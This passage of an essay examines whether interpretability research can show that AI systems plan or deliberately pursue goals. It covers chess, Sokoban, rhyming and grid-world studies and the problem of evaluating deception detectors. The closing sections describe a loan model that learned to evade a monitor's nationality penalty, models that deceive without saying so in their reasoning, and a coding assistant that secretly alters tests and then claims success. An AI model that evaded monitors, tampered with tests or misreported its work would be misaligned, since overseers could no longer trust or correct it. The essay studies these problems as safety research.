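A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then answer yes if only the first is true. Or it could check whether only the left input is on and whether only the right one is, then answer yes if either is true. These methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so we might expect to find out which one the network uses by looking inside it.

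The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

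This is easier to see in a single neuron. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.4 or 0.5 when one is on, and 0.9 when both are on. If we count anything above 0.3 as "yes", the neuron indicates whether at least one input is on, but if we raise the threshold to 0.7, it indicates whether both are. Both readings fit the activations, and each can be part of a different explanation of the network.

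This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which all the available evidence fits several incompatible descriptions equally well. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

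Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation will be enough to choose between competing ones. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They also question whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

These are toy networks, and with only four possible inputs, researchers have few ways to tell explanations apart. A recommender handles far more varied inputs, which may rule out most of the alternative explanations. Méloux and his co-authors accept that the problem might disappear in larger systems, but say someone would have to show why.

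Whether the network objectively runs a search also depends on how the remaining explanations differ. Two engineers could disagree about which neurons hold the forecast for the calm article and still agree that the network makes that forecast and compares it with another, which is enough to keep the claim that it runs a search. But if one good explanation contained a comparison between articles and another contained only reflexes, that claim would be in doubt. We can't list all the explanations of a real recommender, so we don't know which kind of difference to expect.

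### A score for faithful explanations

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up some of the structure in its training data, and that this leaves structure inside the network for us to find. They call the ideal description of this structure the model's *ur-explanation*. An explanation can match it well or badly, so a good explanation must do more than sound plausible.

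They call an explanation *faithful* to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's actual activations over a given range of inputs. Getting the outputs right isn't enough. If System B gives the same outputs as System A, an explanation that mentions forecasts may still be unfaithful to B, because it implies intermediate steps that B doesn't go through.

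This makes faithfulness well defined if we fix the inputs and the measure of closeness, but two explanations can still score equally well. The neuron with activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 fits two readings if we only require a rough match. If we require the exact numbers, neither reading is good enough, and the only perfect explanation of the network is a complete copy of it, which doesn't show whether the network is searching.

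Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They say that we can interpret a network only at a given level and measure of precision, and that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing that a system is safe may require more detail than making a crude adjustment to it. They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique, but the XOR results make this harder to accept, unless we demand so much precision that the explanation no longer simplifies anything.

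The length of a coastline similarly depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets. But everyone who measures carefully with the same ruler will get the same answer, and Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's with any sensible ruler. System A, which forecasts and compares thousands of sequences, may likewise count as searching at any sensible level of precision. A recommender that picks three articles by reflex and then compares them crudely may count at some levels but not others.

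### What makes a number about something

Suppose the engineers settle on a level of precision and find that their recommender does search. It computes a number for each sequence of articles and shows the sequence with the highest number. The number is high whenever the reader would end up with predictable views. It is also high whenever the reader would open articles quickly, and the two go together throughout the data because people with settled views rarely hesitate over a headline. The engineers know that the recommender is searching for whatever the number represents, but they can't tell what that is from the number alone.

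To answer that, they need a *theory of content*, an account of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories, which sometimes differ on what a state represents.

Informational theories start from the idea that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire. A state carries information about something if it makes that thing certain or, in other versions, more probable. The engineers' number carries information about both settled views and quick opening, so this criterion doesn't help them choose between the two.

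Jerry Fodor designed his theory for a similar problem. Someone's concept of a zebra usually responds to zebras, but a painted mule can trigger it too. Fodor said the concept is still about zebras, since it responds to painted mules only because it responds to zebras, and not the other way round. So the engineers could ask whether their number responds to quick opening only because it responds to settled views. To answer that, they would have to work out how the number would change if one occurred without the other.

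According to structural theories, representations work like maps, whose symbols stand in the same relations to one another as the places they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this may not determine what a state refers to, since different sets of things can share the same structure. If quick opening and settled views always rise and fall together, a map of one is also a map of the other.

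On *teleosemantic* theories, what a state represents depends on why it exists. Toads have cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured these cells because they helped toads catch flies. According to Karen Neander, the cells represent small, dark, moving objects, though other philosophers have found it more natural to say they represent flies or food. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives the parts of a network a function in much the same way, because it keeps the weights that reduce errors. The engineers would then ask why training kept their number. If training kept it because it helped to get clicks, they would still have to decide whether it was tracking settled views or quick opening when it helped.

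On this last kind of theory, what a search is for depends partly on the past. Two recommenders with identical weights could be searching for different things if training had produced them for different reasons. We couldn't then determine what each was searching for from a complete description of its current state alone.

Interpretability researchers have more practical criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property, so that a probe can detect it. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. The pattern must also be able to *mis*represent the property, so that a researcher can insert the pattern and make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't.

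We need the second condition because a probe can compute something that the network doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes identified the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could have computed the board from those moves. When researchers edited the activations, the model's moves changed as if the board had changed, which is good evidence that the model was using information about the board.

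These conditions are useful for testing a property a researcher has already thought of, but they don't exclude a closely related property that nobody has tested. For example, "settled views" and "opens articles quickly" could both pass if every reader in the tests has both or neither.

### Something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that a goal need not be completely encoded inside an agent, because it depends partly on the world outside. In their other example, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star has to learn from an astronomer that she is on her way to Venus.

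We could put a yellow sponge in one arm of the maze and some white cheese in the other. If the mouse runs to the sponge, "it wants something yellow" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants cheese", and also better describes what its brain responds to. But if the mouse learned to look for yellow things because that led it to cheese, it would be odd to deny that it had been looking for cheese all along. Both descriptions seem true. The first predicts what the mouse will do when yellow things and cheese are in different places, and the second explains why it searches at all.

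Designers usually need an answer to the first question, but can easily miss it by looking for the wrong thing. Suppose a recommender scores sequences by how quickly the reader will open articles. Engineers who search its activations for anything about politics might find nothing, yet the recommender may still push readers into settled political views because doing so makes them open articles faster. To discover this, the engineers would have to find the score in the activations, work out that it tracks opening speed, and then notice what tends to accompany fast opening in the world.

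Chalmers has since proposed *propositional interpretability*, which aims to describe what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. One goal he suggests is a "thought log", a running record of all the system's relevant attitudes. For the recommender, an entry might be "believes that this reader is undecided about taxes" or "wants this reader to take a side".

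Most current methods provide less than this. A researcher who finds a pattern of activations and labels it "settled views" has proposed a content but not an attitude. The recommender might be predicting settled views, aiming at them or trying to avoid them. Activation interventions can often distinguish these possibilities, as they could for the recommender that forecasts people's views in order to protect them. But the log would also have to specify exactly what each attitude is about, and deciding between "settled" and "quick" would require a theory of content.

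### Trying to detect goals directly

Some researchers have tried to avoid these difficulties by training a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems from examples. An early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), starts from the idea that a policy is more goal-directed the more it resembles one that is nearly optimal for some reward, especially a *sparse* reward, which an agent gets in only a few situations and so has to plan for.

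They first used small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones. The most useful clue was that optimal policies stayed in the same state less often. They then trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on maths problems. Some copies were trained on their errors on every word of their answers, and others on the error for just one randomly chosen word. A classifier learned to use the copies' activations to tell the two groups apart, and it still put copies trained on a different set of maths problems in the right order.

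This is far from detecting a goal. The classifier learned to recognise how often a model had received feedback, which Xu and Rivera offered only as an analogue of sparse reward. Learning from one word at a time doesn't make a model plan for anything. The classifier also couldn't identify which goal a model had. Although the method examines the model's internals, Xu and Rivera say that their definition of goal-directedness relies on the intentional stance, so it was not meant to show that goals are facts about those internals alone.

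Rajcic and Søgaard ran an experiment to show that this kind of approach can't work. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight line could separate, but the points came from different places in each task. They then tested whether probes could identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They mention that the probes may have been at fault, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

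They explain this by *multiple realisability*, the idea that different mechanisms can do the same job. Two networks may pursue cheese in completely different ways, so there may be no common sign of pursuing cheese for a probe to learn.

The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine what it does. We could usually tell which task each network had learned by running it on points from both tasks and checking which points it sorted correctly, unless the same line happened to work for both. So the weights probably contained the information, and the probes failed to extract it.

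Raw weights are particularly hard to probe because many combinations of weights can have exactly the same effect. The layers of a linear network, for example, act together as a single layer, so multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 does the same as multiplying it by −1 and then by −6. A probe given the separate weights has to learn that only their product matters. Researchers more often probe activations, as Xu and Rivera did, and usually train a probe for one network. Rajcic and Søgaard's probe had to work for hundreds of networks, each started from its own random weights. Xu and Rivera's models were all versions of the same original, which may be why their classifier carried over from one to another.

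The networks also lacked the kind of objective that the 2019 definition of an optimiser requires. A network that sorts points doesn't choose actions or compare possible outcomes, so a mechanist would expect to find no goal inside it.

Multiple realisability is still a serious problem for building one detector that recognises a given goal in every system, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether a particular system has that goal. Pendulum clocks and quartz watches share hardly any parts, but we can open either and find out how it keeps time. It takes more work because what we learn from one may not help us with the other.

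Rajcic and Søgaard also describe research on mice that suggests we might look for the wrong kind of internal state. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracked a mouse's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse that tracks its progress doesn't need to represent the goal explicitly. A recommender could work similarly, with internal states that amount to "two more articles to go" and none that represents the reader its recommendations will eventually produce. Engineers who looked only for a representation of that reader would miss the states that track progress.

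## What researchers have found inside systems that plan

Chess is convenient for studying planning inside a network because a good move usually prepares another one, and anyone with a strong chess program can check what that next move should be.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program that tries out lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Even so, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

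The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a smaller version does not, since these seemed most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Leela keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test whether the activations for h4 affected its choice of the knight move.

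The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed position. They then copied the activations for one square from that run into a run on the original position. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the player's second move would land, the correct first move became much less likely. The average effect was equivalent to its probability falling from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the one they had changed and the one where the first move lands, was equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

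A single connection seems to carry much of this information back from the later move to the earlier one. The researchers set its strength to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. A probe also predicted where the later move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

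So Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. This is look-ahead, but it may not be internal search. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies widely between positions. A mechanist would still want to know what score, if any, the network uses to choose among the sequences.

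Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but was not the network's final choice, sometimes even when that move led to checkmate. Someone who holds the interpretive view could say, without examining Leela's internals, that it plays to win, but that description fails in these puzzles.

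The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The squares of future moves still mattered, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But the last few layers favoured safe play, and most of the correct moves began a line that gave up material. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to its opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

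Leela also has a second output, which estimates its chance of winning from any position. Sandmann and his co-authors used this output to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the move Leela chose. It rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of cases. Despite having both look-ahead and this estimate, Leela therefore chose the move with the worse forecast in thousands of puzzles. The network seems to choose partly by something else, so a mechanist couldn't call this estimate its objective.

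"It wants to win but dislikes sacrifices" predicts these moves better than "it wants to win", so it should be the better description on the interpretive view. To apply the counterfactual view, we would need to test whether Leela still avoided the sacrifice in positions where it was equally safe. Leela's training did not call for this caution, at least in these puzzles. When the researchers ran the search that produces its training examples, the search put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move. The network had probably learned a habit that was sensible in ordinary games and applied it where it did harm.

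### Pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, researchers designed a network that learned to play Sokoban very well from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. It also solved more puzzles when given a few extra steps of computation before moving. This looked like planning, but a large set of heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

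In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of this kind. They first specified that, to count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or a mistake. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

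To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 200 puzzles in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never goes here" to the activations for the short route, and a pattern for the direction that led into the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the puzzle by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time. In another 200 puzzles, they got it to push a box the long way round 80.6 per cent of the time. When they instead added random patterns of a similar size to the same layer, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

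These experiments show that the network forms a plan and that the plan guides its actions. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the network seems to detect that a route is bad.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. The researchers could read the plan without a probe, from the network's *channels*, each of which is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. A high number on a square in one of the "right" channels means that the network will push a box right from that square.

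The network's weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. When two paths lead from the same box, the one with higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that let a "down" path and a "right" path suppress each other, both paths stayed active.

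The researchers also tested whether the network depended on these channels. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it could solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board when the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. This suggests that they had understood those weights fairly well.

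Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that the numbers in its path channels act as a learned measure of value. That is a reasonable reading of the 2019 definition. The network has several candidate paths, which targets strengthen and obstacles weaken, and the strongest path wins. No part of the network scores a whole plan, so someone could object that this is closer to competition than evaluation. But a path is unlikely to survive unless it leads from a box to a target, so the selection does concern whether boxes reach targets.

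Training favoured short routes by deducting 0.1 points for each step, but the planner doesn't measure length when it chooses between paths. The numbers in the path channels don't fall as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter path because it is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this discovery to set up a case in which the network took the longer of two paths. So the network seems to search for ways to get boxes onto targets, while its preference for short routes is more like System B's reflexes.

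On the interpretive view, "it wants boxes on targets by the shortest route" describes the network well on ordinary boards, and studying its internals shows where the description will fail. The interventions on its plans were not a counterfactual test of its goals, because they changed how boxes reached the targets without guaranteeing that they would get there. A simple test would start with one box already on a target. If the network planned no pushes for that box unless it was in the way, that would suggest it pushes boxes to get them onto targets.

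### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models produce text one *token* at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, wrote a rhyming couplet, it chose the rhyme well before it reached the last word.

Researchers used a method that separates a model's activations into *features*, patterns that tend to stand for one recognisable thing. After a first line about a carrot that ended with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". These changes had an effect only at the line break.

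When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used another word that rhymed, which suggests that "rabbit" was a means to a rhyme. When they inserted "green", the model gave up the rhyme and wrote a sensible line leading to "green". This is a little like Carlsmith's goal slot, because the researchers could change the word and the same machinery produced a line leading to the new one.

A mechanist would accept that the model represents a future word, uses it, and had more than one candidate. But the experiment doesn't reveal a score that the model uses to choose among them. On the interpretive view, "it is trying to end on a rhyme" was already a good description, and the experiment makes it more precise by showing when the model starts trying. To apply the counterfactual view, we could tell the model that an editor will replace its last word with one that rhymes. If it then stopped preparing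 for a rhyme, we would conclude that it had intended to produce one.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes the study of Claude as qualitative and uses simpler methods to look for the same kind of planning in many models. The researchers could change a model's rhyme, or its answer to a question (such as one with the answer "whale"), by adding a pattern to its activations. This might suggest that most language models plan their rhymes.

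Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a reason to doubt this. They tested models of more than ten sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, more easily in bigger models. But when they replaced the activations there with activations from another run, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on them for the rhyme. At around layer 30 in that model, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the rhyming word in the first line to the line break.

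Both results can be right. Adding a strong pattern to a network shows that the network can respond to that pattern, but not that it normally relies on anything like it. Similarly, if an engineer steered a recommender by adding a forecast of users' views, that wouldn't show that the recommender normally uses such a forecast to choose articles.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a stricter test, under which a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model to produce it and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". The paper reports that this ability increased with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of them had a feature for "accountant" that caused them to write "an". *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses much the same test and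 reports that removing such features changed the output. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

These are short plans for single words. They are evidence that training a model to predict text can produce planning, which some people had doubted, but they are much more limited than System A's forecasts of what a reader will believe next month.

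### A goal, a map and a useless key

The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues more directly addresses what a language model is trying to do. They gave gpt-oss-20b a text grid that used letters and symbols to mark the walls, open squares, goal and model's position. The prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move up, down, left or right. The researchers had also tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model ran into walls and returned to known dead ends so often that its failures would have revealed little about its goals.

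The researchers looked inside the model for a map of the grid. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and trained probes to predict what was at any given position. A non-linear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, with a best result of 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time on the same grids.

The map was imprecise. The probe correctly labelled the goal's square between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal and often missed walls. Its best guess was, on average, less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, perhaps because the model no longer needed the map once it had chosen a move.

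The model's imprecise map of the grid could explain some of its mistakes. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right, but the model's map places it one square too high. Moving up is then a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average across grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistakes were good moves on the map they had decoded. They suggest that many of its failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

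That figure probably makes the model look better than it should. A grid often has more than one good first move, so some mistakes will look sensible on almost any slightly incorrect map. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did. On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87 per cent on the real grid, so some of the blur in the map may have come from the probe. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the goal and the model, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves.

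Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent before. It was better at predicting the first five moves in a row from activations recorded before the reasoning, but it got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. This is only modest evidence of a long plan, because a player who has just moved right will often move right again, and a probe that had learned only what routes usually look like would also beat random guessing. Other probes estimated the model's distance from the goal to within about three steps, which is the kind of progress signal that El-Gaby and colleagues found in mice.

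None of these probes shows that the model used the information they decoded. The researchers tested this by choosing pairs of grids that required different moves and copying activations from one run into the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. The move changed only when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing everything the model computed about a grid is much like showing it another grid, so this doesn't reveal where the goal is represented or how the model uses it.

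The study shows that the model represents roughly where the goal is and has some information about its upcoming moves. It doesn't show that the model compares routes or scores them. On the interpretive view, the model's behaviour is already good evidence that it wants to reach the goal. The probes add to that evidence because they help predict which mistakes it will make.

The useless key is a harder case. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way, and still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs after the researchers removed the door. It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the runs without a door. Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a key. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in a matching grid without a key.

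Removing the door is a rough counterfactual test of whether the model is optimising for the key, because it guarantees that the model can reach the goal without the key. The share of runs in which the model took the key fell from 100 per cent to 17 per cent. So when there was a door, the model mostly took the key to get through it. We still have to explain the 17 per cent of runs in which it took the key when there was no door.

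Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with making progress in games. That could mean it values having a key. It could also have mistakenly believed it would need one, since the prompt explained at some length how keys and doors work, even in grids that had no door. Or it could have a reflex of moving towards keys, much like one of System B's. Some of the moves may just be errors, since a move away from the goal may happen to be towards the key, depending on where the key is. In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key, but only about 3 moves in 100 were mistakes, so this figure rests on few moves.

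On the interpretive view, we should find out which of these descriptions best predicts what the model does in other grids. We could move the key further from the route to see how many extra steps the model will take to get it, or replace it with an equally useless pebble. If the model made long detours for keys and none for pebbles, "it wants keys" would be a good description. If it only occasionally went one square off course, "it wants to reach the goal and is sometimes distracted" would be better. Internal evidence would help if it predicted which grids would distract the model. For example, a probe might find that the model represents a locked door in exactly the runs where it goes for the key.

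The counterfactual view suggests a test that would be very easy to run. Each prompt includes a line stating whether the model is already carrying a key. We could set this to "yes" and leave another key on the grid. If the model stopped making detours for the key, it had been making them in order to have one. Separately, we could tell the model that the grid contains no doors. If that also stopped the detours, the model had been seeking the key only in case there was a door. If neither message made any difference, the model might have a reflex, or it might be trying to collect as many keys as possible. We could use a probe to check that the model had taken in each message.

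A mechanist would need more evidence. The probe for the map had no category for keys, so we don't know how the model represents them. Researchers would first have to find that representation, then show that the model evaluates more than one route, and then find a score that rises when a route passes over the key. The grid with two equally short routes suits this test well because distance to the goal can't explain a difference between their scores. Researchers could then change the model's activations so that it treated the key as an ordinary open square. If the scores became equal and the model's preference between the routes disappeared, we could say that it had been optimising partly for the key. This experiment may be difficult, because researchers haven't yet managed to change the model's move by altering one layer, even when they altered information about the goal itself.

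Even if the model's written reasoning mentions wanting the key, that isn't reliable evidence that the key is its goal. *What's the plan?* cites earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often produced reasoning that justified those answers. A sentence about the key might similarly justify a move that the model was going to make anyway.

Saying that the model optimises for the key would overstate the present evidence. The model has a weak tendency to go towards keys, and either a reflex or a mistaken belief about doors would explain that, even if it doesn't value keys.

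### Concepts a model is ready to mention

Anthropic has since tried to read larger models' internal representations more directly. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for us to report and reason with, while most processing remains automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan to go shopping, which we are aware of, with adjustments to our posture, which we usually don't notice.

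Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each internal activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This shows which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory, report in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that these concepts occupy a band of intermediate layers.

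Unlike earlier methods, this bears on the word "deliberately". If a model has a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, and many others that it can't, we could reserve "deliberate" for outcomes that appear in the small set and guide the model's choice. System B's reflexes would then count as automatic even if a language model had them. This would be a stricter version of the mechanistic view, and it fits how we normally talk about people.

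The lens wouldn't by itself settle whether the model is deliberately pursuing the key, because it identifies a concept but not the model's attitude to it. If we used the lens on gpt-oss-20b and found "key" just before the model turned towards a key, the model might be aiming for the key, or it might only have represented the key as useless. If "key" never appeared, that would count against deliberate pursuit in this sense, but the model could still have a strong automatic tendency to collect keys.

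### What is still missing

The Sokoban network comes closest to demonstrating that a network can learn to search for something, and it searches for what its designers rewarded. None of these studies has found a network that learned from ordinary training to search for an outcome its designers didn't want. Leela's caution about sacrifices is an unwanted preference, but it interferes with the look-ahead and isn't known to be its goal. Researchers auditing language models have uncovered hidden objectives, but other researchers had planted them.

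In language models, researchers have found planned words, blurred maps and the beginnings of routes, but in these experiments they haven't identified a score by which a model compares complete plans. The experiments also concern rhymes and squares on a grid, which researchers can define exactly and check. A forecast of someone's political views would be much harder to recognise in a network's activations, because researchers would first need a good way to measure those views.

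## Whether transparency tools could settle a disputed case

Suppose a company offers the news site a detector that reads a recommender's activations and reports whether it is deliberately changing readers' views. Before relying on it, the engineers would want to know how often it is right. They could test it on recommenders they knew were doing this and others they knew were not, but they want a detector because they can't tell the two kinds apart.

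### Nothing to test the detector on

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe this problem for detectors of *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Strategic deception is one kind of deliberate optimisation, and much of what makes it hard to identify applies to other kinds too.

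To measure how reliable a detector is, we need examples we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. That requires knowing what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve. With language models we are often unsure of both, so Smith and colleagues conclude that we don't yet have the examples we need.

Bad labels could lead us to choose the wrong detector. Suppose we collect 100 conversations in which a model misled someone and label them all as strategic, but only 40 are, and in the other 60 the model misled people by reflex. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag 40 of them and score 40 per cent. A detector that responded only to the reflex would score 60 per cent, so we would prefer it, although it would miss every strategic case.

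It is often hard to tell a reflex from a strategy. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining works. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and only this counts as strategic. To find out whether the dog is more like the poker player, we could watch what it does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it still whines the same way, it has probably learned a habit.

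The same question arises about a language model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it made a decision from the summary. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or only acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and his co-authors would guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say that someone would have to investigate.

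Researchers have often produced examples of deception by putting a model in a story, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, tells the model it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked this model who was most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

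A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, Gemini wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen, and a detector that didn't flag the claim would be correct.

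These cases are hard because the intentional stance needs more information than we have. We can often work out what someone wants, believes or does if we know the other two. For example, we can learn what an animal believes by watching it because we already know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we may know only the behaviour. In an ordinary conversation, that behaviour is all writing, so we have no other actions to compare with the model's words.

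The argument doesn't depend on rejecting the mechanistic view, so it applies to mechanists too. Smith and colleagues take the interpretive view of beliefs and still find the labels uncertain.

The argument is strongest against classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, and weaker against the kind of work researchers did on the Sokoban network. They didn't need other networks that they already knew to be planning, because they could follow how this one built a path and change its weights to see what happened. If engineers could trace System A's forecasts through to its choices in the same way, they would have good evidence without any labels. But researchers are far from being able to do this for the goals of a large language model.

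### Ways round the missing labels

We could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it is trying to mislead anyone. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But we would still have to know what the model believes, and decide whether a character's line in a story counts as a false statement.

We could also use a model's written reasoning to label it as deceptive or honest. If it writes that it intends to mislead its user, we can be fairly sure that it is deceptive, and Smith and colleagues considered this sound for the models of 2025. However, we would label a model as honest whenever it deceived someone without writing about it, so a detector that only recognised talk of deception would get a perfect score on these labels. Future models might deceive without mentioning it because they can do more before they write anything, because they encode what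 they write, or because they no longer reason in words.

Models that take real actions give us more evidence. If a coding assistant secretly alters the tests and then says its program works, its actions contradict its words. But a model's behaviour in a complicated setting often has many possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues suspect that many such cases are reflexes.

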